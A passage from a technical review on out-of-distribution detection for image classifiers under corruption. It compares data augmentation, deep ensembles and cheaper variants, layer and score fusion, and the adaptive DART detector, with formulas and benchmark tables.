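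At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct on a ResNet-50 responded more strongly to the restyled known classes than to the new ones. With such a detector, an operator can't catch a large share of the new classes without also flagging many restyled pictures of known ones. The imbalance was weaker for MSP. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also ran the detectors on networks with random weights, and several scores still reacted strongly to the change in style. These results show that a detector can respond to appearance without any learned knowledge of the classes, but they don't give a false-alarm rate for corruption, because painting and noise change an image in different ways.

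They cite four earlier studies which found that newer detectors are no better than MSP at failure detection, and they found the same in their own experiments with nine detectors on 13 architectures. The newer detectors improved on earlier benchmarks mainly by giving normal scores to known objects that the classifier had misclassified. On a new-class benchmark, that counts as success because the objects belong to known classes. On heavily corrupted photos, where the classifier makes many mistakes, the detector lets through the errors an operator most wants to see. MSP should therefore stay in any corruption test that includes failure detection, even if it did badly on clean new classes.

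### What training on altered images recovers

Data augmentation trains the classifier on altered copies of its training images, so that changes in appearance affect the classifier's features less. Zhang and colleagues retested three scores on ImageNet-1K after several kinds of augmentation. The table shows the near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC (%) in the full-spectrum test, along with classification accuracy on the pooled ID images. SHE compares an image's features with a pattern stored for the predicted class.

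| Training | MSP | GradNorm | SHE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.8 / 72.3 | 62.7 / 83.5 | 61.2 / 83.0 | 54.4 |
| AugMix | 63.1 / 74.6 | 67.1 / 81.3 | 69.7 / 83.1 | 57.5 |
| DeepAugment | 63.5 / 75.4 | 65.7 / 76.3 | 68.3 / 78.9 | 57.8 |
| StyleAugment | 62.1 / 74.4 | 65.3 / 81.6 | 66.6 / 82.6 | 55.4 |
| PixMix | 62.5 / 73.5 | 61.1 / 70.0 | 65.0 / 77.0 | 57.3 |

AugMix raises SHE's score on near-OOD images by 8.5 points, two thirds of what SHE lost when shifted images were added to the test. This puts SHE with AugMix above MOS. MSP regains only 2.4 of the 15 points it lost, and some of that gain comes from clean images, where AugMix adds 1.5 points. On the shifted images alone, MSP rises from about 47% to 50%, so it still can't distinguish shifted known objects from new objects.

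Far-OOD results are mixed. Every augmentation in the table lowers GradNorm's score, and all but AugMix lower SHE's. PixMix, which mixes fractals and other patterns into the training images, lowers GradNorm's score from 83.5% to 70.0%. An operator who retrains the classifier to cope with noise therefore has to rerun the clean tests too, because retraining may make previously easy inputs harder to detect.

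Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images make the network rely less on surface patterns that happen to accompany a class and more on the object itself. This would explain why near-OOD detection improves, but not why far-OOD detection gets worse, which they leave to future research. Most of the shifted images in the test are restyled pictures, so it can't measure how much of the benefit applies to corrupted images.

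The CIFAR-100 results of Lee and colleagues are a more direct check on whether augmentation protects detection under heavy corruption, because their WideResNet was trained with AugMix. MSP on that network still fell from 75.3% to 61.6% at severity 5. Augmentation clearly didn't prevent a large loss, though we can't tell how much worse MSP would have done without it, because there was no comparison network trained without AugMix.

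Another option is to build the classifier on a large pretrained network. Zhang and colleagues compared a supervised transformer with a simple classifier on top of DINOv2, a network of the same size that Meta trained on a large image collection without labels. DINOv2 did better in every OOD comparison, with and without shifted images. Lee and colleagues tested CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The basic detector for CLIP, called MCM, applies a softmax to the similarity between an image and each class name. Its score fell 15 points at severity 5, from 96.4% to 81.4%. MSP lost about as much on RegNetY, so CLIP's advantage came from its higher starting point. CLIP's training captions probably covered many of the supposedly new objects, so it may do less well on objects that are rare on the internet.

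### Slight damage

For most deployments, the results at severities 1 and 2 matter most, since a working phone, for example, wouldn't produce images like those at severity 5 in ImageNet-C. These comparisons don't provide results for the two lower severities. Lee and colleagues tested the existing detectors only on clean images and at severity 5. Zhang and colleagues pooled all five severities, and Yang and colleagues (2022) didn't state which they used.

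One example suggests that mild changes can affect detection. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in slightly on a photo of an ostrich, a known class. The classifier's answer stayed the same, but the photo looked much more like a new class by two of the scores. Its position among the images of new classes shifted by 38.4% with ViM and 39.6% with ReAct. They chose this photo as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such shifts occur.

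Interpolating between the clean and severity 5 results would be unreliable. In the single-feature example, the distance score loses six points when blur adds 0.5 to the feature, then 25 points when the amount added grows from 1 to 1.5. If real detectors behave like this, a collapse at severity 5 could follow almost no loss at severity 1. ODIN's results on RegNetY are nearly equal on clean images (81.9%) and at severity 5 (80.0%), but its score might still get worse in between and then recover for reasons unrelated to recognizing new classes.

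An operator can fill this gap with little effort, since detectors that need no retraining can run on any set of damaged images. The test should include MSP, energy, ODIN and a Mahalanobis distance with unit-length features, however they rank on clean photos. It should also include ViM and plain Mahalanobis distance at severities 1 and 2 if they did well on clean photos, because the evidence against them comes from heavy damage. For each detector, the operator should plot the scores of the same photos at every severity tested, to see whether the scores for known and new objects shift together or cross.

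## Ensembling several trained networks

Operators who followed the shortlist test trained their classifier three times to see how much results vary between runs, and they can combine those three networks into a deep ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the "de facto gold standard" for estimating uncertainty in deep learning. So they are an obvious thing to try on corrupted images, where training on altered images recovered only part of the performance that detectors lost.

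### Training the networks and combining their outputs

Building a deep ensemble takes four steps:

1. Choose one architecture, one training set and one training recipe.
2. Train $M$ networks separately. Each starts from its own random weights and sees the training images in its own random order. Five networks is a common choice.
3. Run every new image through all $M$ networks.
4. Combine the results into one OOD score.

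The random starts matter because networks with different starting weights reach different solutions that fit the training data about equally well. According to the research that Gillis and Trappenberg review, barriers separate these solutions, so gradually changing one network's weights into another's would produce intermediate networks that fit the data badly. The hope is that the trained networks make similar predictions on familiar images and different predictions on unfamiliar ones.

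The fourth step can be done in three ways. The first is to average the probabilities. If network $m$ gives class $c$ the probability $p_c^{(m)}(x)$, the ensemble's probability is

$$\bar p_c(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_c^{(m)}(x)$$

The evaluator then computes either the MSP of $\bar p$ or its entropy $H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log_2 \bar p_c$, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes.

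Another option is to compute an OOD score for each network and average the scores, as Fort (2022) does in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*:

$$S_{\text{ens}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} S_m(x)$$

Averaging the networks' scores works for any detector, including Mahalanobis and KNN, which don't produce probabilities. But distances in one network's features may be several times larger than in another's, and the larger ones would then dominate the average. To prevent this, the evaluator can subtract each network's mean score on clean validation images and divide by the standard deviation of those scores.

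The last option is to measure how much the networks disagree. The usual measure is mutual information, the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual networks:

$$\text{MI}(x) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right)$$

These options can give very different results for the same image. Suppose two networks classify images as either beagle or basset hound. The first column gives each network's probability for beagle.

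| Probability of beagle | MSP score from averaged probabilities | Average of the two MSP scores | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 | 0 bits |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 bits |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | −0.50 | −0.95 | 0.71 bits |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.60 | 0.03 bits |

In the third row, the networks confidently contradict each other. Averaging their MSP scores hides the disagreement, because the result is the same as when both networks are confident that the dog is a beagle. Averaging the probabilities before computing MSP is therefore better.

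Mutual information could help with corrupted images by separating blurred dogs from cats, though the separation may be less clean in practice. Blur might leave both networks unsure between the same two breeds, as in the second row, while a cat might lead each network to a different confident guess, as in the third. Entropy is equally high in both cases, but mutual information is high only for the cat. However, Gillis and Trappenberg note that networks lose their common reference under shift and extrapolate independently, so heavy blur could also lead the networks to different confident guesses about a beagle.

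They also discuss a known weakness of mutual information, which the fourth row illustrates. The networks prefer different breeds, but because neither is confident, their mutual information is close to zero. Measures that compare the networks in pairs can respond more strongly to such differences. One of them, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs, has no upper limit, so a single network that gives some class a probability near zero can dominate the score.

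### What averaging can repair

Averaging the networks' OOD scores helps to the extent that the networks make different errors. If only one network wrongly gives a beagle a high score, averaging reduces the error. But every network may give a high score to a beagle in a Halloween costume, and then the average is high too.

To put numbers on this, suppose that each network's scores have a variance of 1 within each group, dogs or cats, and that the scores of any two networks have a correlation of $r$ within the group. The variance of the average is then

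$$\text{Var}(S_{\text{ens}}) = \frac{1}{M^2}\bigl[M + M(M-1)\,r\bigr] = r + \frac{1-r}{M}$$

Averaging five networks cuts the variance to a fifth if their errors are unrelated ($r = 0$), but changes nothing if the networks are identical ($r = 1$). For any $r$ below 1, an ensemble of $M$ networks achieves $1 - 1/M$ of the largest possible reduction, so five networks give 80% of it and ten give 90%.

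The invented detector from the corruption test gave clean dogs scores around 0 and clean cats scores around 3. If five such networks have $r = 0.5$, their average score has a variance of 0.6, or a standard deviation of 0.77. In the table, blur adds 1 to every network's score for every dog, and the cats stay clean. The operator resets the threshold for each ensemble to flag 5% of clean dogs.

| Networks | Variance | AUROC, no corruption | AUROC, only dogs blurred | Blurred dogs flagged |
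|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 99.3% | 94.9% | 31% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 99.7% | 96.6% | 36% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 99.8% | 97.2% | 38% |
| No limit | 0.50 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 41% |

Averaging the scores of five networks recovers more than half of the AUROC lost to blur, but it also flags more blurred dogs than a single network does. Averaging narrows the spread of clean dogs' scores, so the threshold that flags 5% of them drops from 1.645 to 1.27. Blur adds 1 to each network's score and therefore 1 to the average, so more blurred dogs score above the lower threshold.

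In return, the ensemble misses 1% of clean cats instead of 9%. An operator who sets the threshold in the usual way, from clean in-distribution images, therefore gets the whole benefit as fewer missed cats, with no reduction in false alarms. An operator who would rather have fewer false alarms can leave the threshold at 1.645. The five networks then flag 20% of blurred dogs and miss 4% of cats, and both rates are lower than the single network's.

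If blur changes the networks' scores by different amounts, the ensemble's average score changes by the mean of those amounts. For example, if five networks' scores rise by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, their average rises by 1. The changes would cancel only if blur raised some networks' scores and lowered others'.

Averaging can also make a bad detector worse. Suppose corruption reverses the order of the scores, so that the dogs' mean is 1 above the cats'. A single network then has an AUROC of 24%, and averaging five lowers it to 18%, because averaging removes some of the noise that puts pairs in the right order by chance. This could happen in practice, since heavy corruption pushed the AUROC of ViM and plain Mahalanobis distance far below 50% on both ImageNet networks that Lee and colleagues (2026) tested. If two different architectures fail in the same direction, several networks with the same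 architecture are likely to as well.

An operator can estimate how much an ensemble would help before training all of it. Two networks and the clean and blurred copies of the same photos are enough:

- Compute the correlation between the two networks' scores, separately for known and new classes, and put it into the variance formula. With 300 photos in a group, an estimate near 0.5 is uncertain by less than 0.1 either way.
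- For each network, subtract every clean photo's score from the score of its blurred copy and average the differences. If both networks shift in the same direction by a similar amount, more networks won't remove the shift.

The first calculation should be repeated on the blurred photos, since corruption may change how closely the networks agree.

### How many networks are worth training

Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, tested ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their score, like mutual information, measures disagreement between the networks. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability the networks give. The score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy possible for class probabilities within those limits. The table gives the AUROC in percent on clean images for the standard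 ensemble of independently trained networks. The last column shows deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), which needs only one network. DDU fits a normal distribution to the features of each training class and flags images whose features are improbable under all of them.

| OOD set | 5 networks | 10 networks | 20 networks | DDU, 1 network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 94.3 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.3 |
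| Places365 | 90.4 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 96.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.5 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.9 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 89.2 |
| ImageNet | 87.9 | 88.6 | 89.0 | 96.9 |

Going from 5 to 20 networks takes four times the compute and adds between 1.1 and 1.4 points. On most sets this gain is many times larger than the spread over repeated runs, so it is probably real. Still, few operators would train and run 15 more networks to get it. The table can't show how much the first five networks add, because the score is always zero for a single network.

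Two other kinds of ensemble in the same comparison did not improve on house numbers when they grew from 10 to 20 networks. One uses networks that output a lower and an upper probability for each class. Its AUROC was 93.8% with 5 networks, 94.4% with 10 and 94.3% with 20. The other stops some networks' training early so that they fit the data less closely. Its AUROC was 91.7% with 5 networks, 92.1% with 10 and 91.7% with 20. On the other four sets, both kinds improved by one or two points between 5 and 20 networks.

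DDU beats even an ensemble of 20 networks on three of the sets, but it does worst on CIFAR-100, the only set here from the same parent collection as CIFAR-10. DDU may therefore be responding partly to differences in sharpness or processing between the image collections, in which case corruption would probably make it less reliable. Like Mahalanobis distance, it also compares new images with a stored record of clean training features. An operator could reasonably add DDU to the corruption test, but these figures don't justify choosing it over an ensemble.

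Instead of adding networks, one can try to improve each one with a Bayesian treatment, which replaces the trained network with a distribution of similar networks and averages over samples from it. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, compared ensembles with and without this treatment on two image datasets, a film review dataset and a molecule dataset. They trained each model 30 times and formed ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 networks.

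In small ensembles, the Bayesian treatment generally improved both predictions on familiar data and OOD detection. With 10 or more networks, it still improved OOD detection, but only very slightly, and it made the predicted probabilities on familiar data worse. Jordahn and colleagues recommend considering a Bayesian last layer when memory allows only a few networks, and otherwise adding ordinary ones. They also tried giving better networks more weight in their Bayesian ensembles on the two image datasets. The best weights were almost equal, so a plain average is good enough when all the networks are trained the same way.

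### Cross-validation networks are not a deep ensemble

Some developers already have five networks from five-fold cross-validation, in which they split the training data into five parts and train each network on four of them, leaving out a different part each time. If most of the photos of a rare breed fall in one part, the network trained without them may disagree with the others about that breed. An OOD detector based on disagreement would then flag the breed, even though the full training set covers it well.

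In *Lost in the Folds*, Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) found that medical researchers often confuse deep ensembles with sets of networks from cross-validation. They examined 14 papers on segmentation, in which a network outlines organs or lesions in a scan. Ten claimed to use a deep ensemble, but seven of those had used networks from cross-validation.

They then compared five cross-validation networks with five networks trained on all the data from different random starts, using three datasets of MRI scans, CT scans and retinal photographs. The two ensembles were about equally accurate at outlining. The second ensemble was better calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence was closer to how often it was right. The average calibration error fell from 19.3% to 16.7% on MRI, from 19.6% to 18.3% on CT and from 19.9% to 17.9% on retinal photographs.

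Disagreement among the independent networks was also a slightly better guide to which outlines were poor. On the standard measure, where lower is better, the three results improved from 9.7 to 9.3, 4.6 to 4.4 and 5.7 to 5.5, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The independent networks also had 25% more training data each, which may account for some of their advantage.

On images from other hospitals or with unusual pathologies, neither ensemble was consistently better. These test sets were small (4 MRI scans, 23 CT scans and 95 retinal photographs). Kirscher and colleagues tested whether disagreement predicts errors, not whether it finds new classes, so the study is more relevant to failure detection than to OOD detection.

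Cross-validation networks are still worth trying, because they need no extra training if they already exist. On two of the three datasets, their disagreement better matched disagreement between human experts. But a paper that reports results for a "deep ensemble" should state whether every network was trained on the same data, and a reader who plans to copy the method should check this.

### Tests on damaged images

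The best-known evidence on ensembles and corruption comes from Ovadia and colleagues (2019), who measured how accuracy and calibration change as corruption gets more severe. Gillis and Trappenberg call these tests the canonical demonstration that ensembles "degrade most gracefully". Ensembles generally did better than Monte Carlo dropout, a method that needs less computation and runs one network several times, switching off random units each time. Ovadia and colleagues also showed that good calibration on clean images only weakly predicts behaviour under shift.

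Graceful degradation of this kind is useful for labelling blurred dogs, but it doesn't show that an ensemble can tell a blurred dog from a blurred cat. An ensemble that appropriately lowers its confidence on every blurred photo will be very well calibrated, and a detector with a fixed threshold on that confidence will flag more blurred dogs. Under the policy of accepting every dog, better calibration can therefore mean more false alarms.

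Calibration is more directly useful for failure detection, and there is some evidence that a measure of variation does better than confidence there. Gruber and Buettner (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition*, derived a measure called Bregman information, which generalizes variance. For a classifier, it can be written with the energy score:

$$B(x) = E(\bar f) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} E\!\left(f^{(m)}\right)$$

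Here $f^{(m)}$ holds the logits of prediction $m$, $\bar f$ is the average of those logits over all the predictions, and $E$ is the energy. $B$ is zero when all the predictions have the same logits and grows as they diverge.

Gruber and Buettner discarded the images with the highest uncertainty and measured accuracy on the rest. To restore accuracy on severely corrupted images to its validation-set level, they had to discard about 7% of in-domain images when they measured uncertainty with Bregman information and about 14% when they used the classifier's confidence. An operator using Bregman information would therefore review about half as many ordinary photos for the same accuracy. Every image in this test belongs to a known class, so the result supports using variation to catch the classifier's errors, but not to detect images from unknown classes.

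Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) come closer to testing OOD detection under corruption with MARVEL, a medical detector that combines several classifiers. They tested it on new disease classes, corrupted medical images and ordinary photographs, and counted all of these as OOD. They report lower FPR95 than earlier methods on all three of their medical datasets. But their benchmark counts flagging a corrupted image as correct, whereas the dog classifier's operator may want damaged photos to pass. The classifiers also differ by design. Each is trained with a different assumption about how common the classes are, and a further one learns from example outliers, so the improvement doesn't show what random restarts alone would achieve.

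Measuring what an ensemble adds under corruption requires running a single network and an ensemble on the same corrupted images of known and new classes. Neither Hofman and colleagues nor Jordahn and colleagues did this, since their OOD sets were other datasets rather than corrupted images. An operator can run this comparison with the grid from the corruption test. The ensemble's result should be compared with the average result of its members, because comparing it with the weakest member would exaggerate the gain. The ensemble also needs its own threshold, set on clean images after averaging its members' outputs.

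Deliberate attacks are a separate problem. An attacker can compute small changes to an image that fool all the networks at once, although Fort found that ensembles resist such changes better than single detectors.

### Would one better network do as well?

Gillis and Trappenberg cite three papers arguing that ensembles get too much credit. Abe and colleagues (2022) found that much of an ensemble's benefit can be achieved with less computation. Ashukha and colleagues (2020) showed that common measures of uncertainty on familiar data exaggerate the gains from ensembling unless researchers calibrate the methods before comparing them. Rahaman and Thiery (2021) found that the advantage narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated.

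The point about calibration matters less for OOD detection than for predicted probabilities. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number chosen on validation data. With two classes, this changes the top probabilities but not the order of the images, so the AUROC of MSP stays the same. With more classes, the order can change, but the score gains no new information. Averaging networks can change the order much more, because each network contributes features that the others lack. Gillis and Trappenberg also point out that a network calibrated on familiar data can still be confidently wrong under shift.

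It is harder to answer the objection that one larger network might do as well as an ensemble. On Rozumnyi and colleagues' hard OOD set, switching from ResNet-50 to EVA02-L cut MSP's misses by about 15 points. Hofman and colleagues' ensembles gained little more than a point from 15 extra networks, though on easier images and with a different metric. Most operators can't match EVA02-L's training data, but they can download a pretrained model.

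Ensembling large pretrained networks may also bring less benefit. Gillis and Trappenberg describe work by Kirsch (2025), who found that the members of an ensemble of large models can behave like far fewer separate models, so their predictions differ less. Fine-tuning the same downloaded network five times carries a similar risk, because all five copies start with the same features. That would mean a high $r$ in the variance formula. With $r = 0.9$, five networks raise the AUROC on blurred dogs from 92.1% to only 93.0%, compared with 96.6% when $r$ is 0.5.

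On this evidence, an operator with a small network trained from scratch should first test a stronger pretrained one. If the stronger network is too slow for the device, or if the task is unlike anything in its training data, a small ensemble is a sensible alternative. The fairest comparison uses equal compute for both options, as Gillis and Trappenberg recommend, because a five-network ensemble that outperforms one of its members may still perform worse than a single network that uses as much compute as all five.

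### Cost

An ensemble takes much more computation to train and run than a single network. Hofman and colleagues needed about 36 minutes to train one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and almost six hours to train ten. Inference took 11.4 seconds for the ten networks and 1.5 seconds for their own single-network method. Separate processors can run the networks at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

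Ensembling also multiplies the storage needed by scores that keep a record of the training data. With five ResNet-18 networks, KNN's record for CIFAR-10 grows to about 128 million numbers. An operator short of memory could use MSP or energy with the ensemble instead.

The extra training can also make updates harder. To add a breed, the operator has to retrain all five networks and set the threshold again on their new average.

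### Cheaper variants

Several methods try to get the benefit of an ensemble from one training run. The table uses Gillis and Trappenberg's figures for resource use, measured relative to one ordinary network.

| Method | Where the different predictions come from | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | separate training runs | $M$ | $M$ |
| Snapshot ensemble | copies saved during one run as the learning rate rises and falls | 1 | $M$ |
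| SWAG | random draws from a normal distribution fitted to the weights late in training | 1 | 1 per draw |
| Monte Carlo dropout | random units switched off at each pass | 1 | 1 per pass |
| Sub-ensemble | shared early layers, separate later layers | slightly over 1 | later layers $M$ times |
| BatchEnsemble | one set of weights, rescaled for each member | 1 | 1 batched pass |

BatchEnsemble shows how far sharing can go. Each layer has one weight matrix $W$, and member $m$ has two short vectors $a_m$ and $b_m$ that rescale its entries:

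$$W_m = W \odot (a_m b_m^{\top})$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes elementwise multiplication. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the members share 262,144 weights, and each adds only 1,024 numbers of its own.

This saving reduces the members' diversity. Gillis and Trappenberg report a 2026 finding by Zamyatin and colleagues that BatchEnsemble's members make nearly identical predictions, because training pushes the shared weights in the same direction for all of them. The survey rates BatchEnsemble's OOD detection as near or below the MSP baseline. In the variance formula, such members have an $r$ close to 1, so averaging them barely reduces the variance.

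Snapshot ensembles, SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout have a milder form of the same problem. Their members usually stay close to one solution, while separate training runs reach different ones. The survey places all three between MSP and deep ensembles for OOD detection, though it bases its rating of snapshot ensembles on how the method works rather than on direct tests. Combining SWAG with several separate runs closes much of the gap to deep ensembles, but requires the compute for those runs.

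Other methods need only one pass through one network. SNGP changes the network so that images that look very different also have very different features, then replaces the last layer with one that becomes less certain far from the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg report that SNGP matches deep ensembles on OOD detection with little more computation than a single network. Blur changes an image's appearance, and SNGP is designed to preserve such changes in its features, which could be a disadvantage for an operator who wants to accept blurred dogs. SNGP might suit an operator who wants damaged images flagged, but both uses need testing.

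Hofman and colleagues propose a method that can be added to an existing network without retraining. It raises and lowers each class's logit as far as possible while keeping the likelihood of the training labels at or above a set fraction of its original value, then uses the resulting range of probabilities in place of disagreement between networks. At the fraction used in their comparison of ensemble sizes, the method's AUROC was three to six points below that of five independent networks. The AUROC is also sensitive to that fraction. On house numbers, it was 88.5% when the fraction was 95%, and 74.4% when the fraction was 80%.

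Before adopting one of these variants, an operator can measure $r$ between two of the variant's members on clean photos and compare it with $r$ between two separately trained networks. If the variant's members are much more alike, it saves resources mostly by giving up diversity. An operator who already has three separately trained networks can skip this step and test those first. By the variance formula, three networks achieve two thirds of the variance reduction that an unlimited number would.

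## Combining layers or detectors within one network

An operator who lacks the resources for a network ensemble can combine several scores from one network instead. This could help under corruption if the scores fail on different images. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives the usual reason for combining scores, which is that no single score performs well in every regime, and cites the BROAD benchmark among other work.

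### Why layers fail differently

Early layers of an image network respond mainly to edges and textures, while later layers respond to objects and their parts. Lee and colleagues (2026) plotted how well layers at each depth separate CIFAR-100 images from LSUN scenes when both have the same corruption. Defocus blur weakened the separation in early layers, and Gaussian noise weakened it in deep ones. With texture photographs as the OOD set, noise again weakened separation more in deep layers, while motion blur and brightness changes weakened it more in early ones.

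Blur hurts early layers because it removes the fine detail they use. Noise disturbs edges too, but it hurts deep layers more, perhaps because its effects build up as the signal passes through the network. Under Gaussian noise on the LSUN scenes, however, features from the last of the network's three blocks sometimes did better than all layers combined. The damage in "deep layers" may therefore lie mostly in the final outputs.

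Guille-Escuret and colleagues measured how well Mahalanobis distance at different depths of a ResNet-50 separates corrupted images from clean ones. The table gives the AUROC in percent at corruption severity 5.

| Corruption | First block | Last layer | All layers, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 46.4 | 68.9 | 92.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 98.3 | 96.4 | 99.5 |
| Snow | 88.7 | 78.7 | 91.3 |
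| Brightness | 72.7 | 57.0 | 74.0 |

The first block hardly reacts to blur but detects noise almost perfectly. On a vision transformer, the AUROC for snow was 7.0% at the first block and 85.1% at the last layer, so snowy images nearly always looked more typical than clean ones at the first block.

These results favour combining layers if the operator wants damaged photos flagged, but they are a reason for caution if the detector should accept blurred photos of known classes, such as dogs. On the transformer, averaging all layers improved the detection of corruption but lowered the AUROC for new classes from 97.4% to 89.2%.

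### Four ways to combine scores

As with separate networks, the simplest method is to standardize each score with its mean $m_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$ on clean validation images, then average the $K$ results:

$$S_{\text{avg}}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{S_k(x)-m_k}{s_k}$$

A weighted sum gives some scores more influence than others. Logistic regression can learn the weights, but it needs examples of both ID and OOD inputs. When no OOD images are available, developers can use substitutes. Lee and colleagues used images altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for their layer ensemble. FGSM changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The resulting weights favour layers that react to such changes, which may not be the layers that recognize objects.

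Scores can also be multiplied, but multiplying positive scores still weights them implicitly, because scores that vary by larger factors have more influence on the product. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) addresses the scale problem by replacing a detector's score with the share of ID validation images that score at least as high. It then multiplies this share by a second score, computed from weighted logical rules about what the image shows. If the share is found by simple counting, every image that scores above all the validation images gets zero, so the product can't be used to rank those images against each other. Fitting a smooth distribution to the validation scores avoids this.

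The fourth method fits a probability distribution to the whole list of scores and flags unlikely combinations. Suppose two standardized scores have a correlation of 0.9 on clean dog photos. A photo with scores of 1.5 and 1.5 is fairly ordinary, but one with 1.5 and −1.5 is very unusual because the two scores normally move together. Averaging would miss the second photo because its scores average to zero. Its squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the scores is 45, compared with 2.4 for the first photo.

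| Method | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Standardize and average | clean ID images |
| Learned weighted sum | ID images, plus OOD images or substitutes |
| Product | clean ID images to put the scores on comparable scales |
| Density model | clean ID images, often thousands of them |

### One layer against several

Lee and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance both on the last feature layer alone and as a weighted sum over several layers. This is the best-controlled published comparison of a layer ensemble with a single layer under corruption, because the distance, network and images stay the same. The table gives the AUROC on clean images, then at severity 5 with both ID and OOD images corrupted. The last column gives results for the single-layer distance with feature vectors scaled to length one, which takes less computation than the layer ensemble.

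| Network and known classes | One layer | Several layers | One layer, unit-length features |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY, ImageNet | 80.6 → 26.3 | 86.9 → 36.4 | 90.5 → 62.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 89.0 → 22.2 | 70.1 → 48.7 | 92.9 → 75.9 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 70.0 → 59.2 | 86.4 → 61.0 | 75.5 → 63.3 |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | 35.6 → 32.4 | 88.4 → 66.0 | 87.1 → 66.3 |
| Swin-T, CIFAR-100 | 41.1 → 33.1 | 45.5 → 33.8 | 91.5 → 69.8 |

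The gain on clean images doesn't predict the gain under corruption. On the WideResNet, combining several layers adds 16 points on clean images but less than two on corrupted ones. On ResNet-50, it subtracts 19 points on clean images but adds 26 on corrupted ones.

Even when combining still helps under corruption, the detector may be useless. Under corruption, RegNetY's AUROC improves by ten points but only reaches 36.4%, well below chance. On ImageNet-O alone, the AUROC rises from 50.3% to 58.8%.

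The small average gain on the WideResNet also combines large gains on some datasets with large losses on others. Under corruption, using several layers raised the AUROC by 18 points on house numbers and nine on textures, but lowered it by four to nine points on the three sets of scene photographs. The early layers seem to help mainly where the new images have distinctive surface patterns.

The learned weights may explain part of the ResNet-50 result, since FGSM changes are a poor substitute for new classes. Repeating the test with equal weights would show whether the weights or the layers caused the loss. On all five networks, scaling the features of one layer did better under corruption than combining several layers, although the difference on ViT-Tiny was negligible. Scaling also requires no weights or extra layers, so it is the better method for an operator to try first.

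### DART's moving reference

DART, which learns its reference from incoming images, also combines layers. For each layer, it stores two feature vectors, called prototypes, which estimate the centres of the current known and new images. It works as follows:

1. Compute the MSP of every image in the first batch and split the batch in two. Otsu's method chooses the cut that makes each group's scores as similar as possible.
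2. At each layer, average the features of each group to get the first ID prototype $p_l^{\text{ID}}$ and OOD prototype $p_l^{\text{OOD}}$.
3. For each later batch, measure every image's distance from both prototypes and split the images again with Otsu's method, this time by relative distance.
4. Discard images unusually far from their assigned prototype, and average the rest of each group.
5. Move each prototype 20% of the way towards its group's new average.

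With $z_l(x)$ for the features at layer $l$, and the sign reversed so that higher means more likely OOD, the final score is the average relative distance over $L$ layers:

$$S_{\text{DART}}(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\lVert z_l(x)-p_l^{\text{ID}}\rVert}{\lVert z_l(x)-p_l^{\text{ID}}\rVert + \lVert z_l(x)-p_l^{\text{OOD}}\rVert}$$

Each layer contributes a number between 0 and 1, so DART can average them without standardizing.

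DART's prototypes can end up on the wrong sides. In the earlier one-feature example, clean dogs were at 0 and clean cats at −3, and heavy blur added 3 to both. Suppose the ID prototype is at 0 and the OOD prototype at −3 when the blur begins. The cats are now at 0, on the ID prototype, so DART labels them as known and the dogs, now at 3, as new. Later updates reinforce the mistake by moving the OOD prototype towards the dogs.

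To correct this, DART uses MSP every ten batches to separately estimate where the known images are. It swaps the prototypes if the stored ID prototype is more than twice as far from this estimate as the OOD prototype is, and also points in a less similar direction. In the example, if MSP still identifies the dogs, the distance condition is met after seven batches. Until the swap, the detector accepts cats and flags dogs. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, this correction raised the average AUROC from 74.3% to 77.7%, with most of the gain coming from house numbers and textures.

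### How much comes from fusion and how much from adaptation

DART reached an average AUROC of 89.1% on corrupted ImageNet images with RegNetY and 77.7% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images with the WideResNet. Lee and colleagues also ran it on each layer separately, with textures as the OOD set for CIFAR-100. Combining the layers gave a higher average over the 15 corruptions than any single layer. Results also varied less across corruptions, with a standard deviation of 17 points compared with 26 for the best single layer. Combining layers therefore protected against choosing one that happens to fail, though results on some corruptions were still far below the average.

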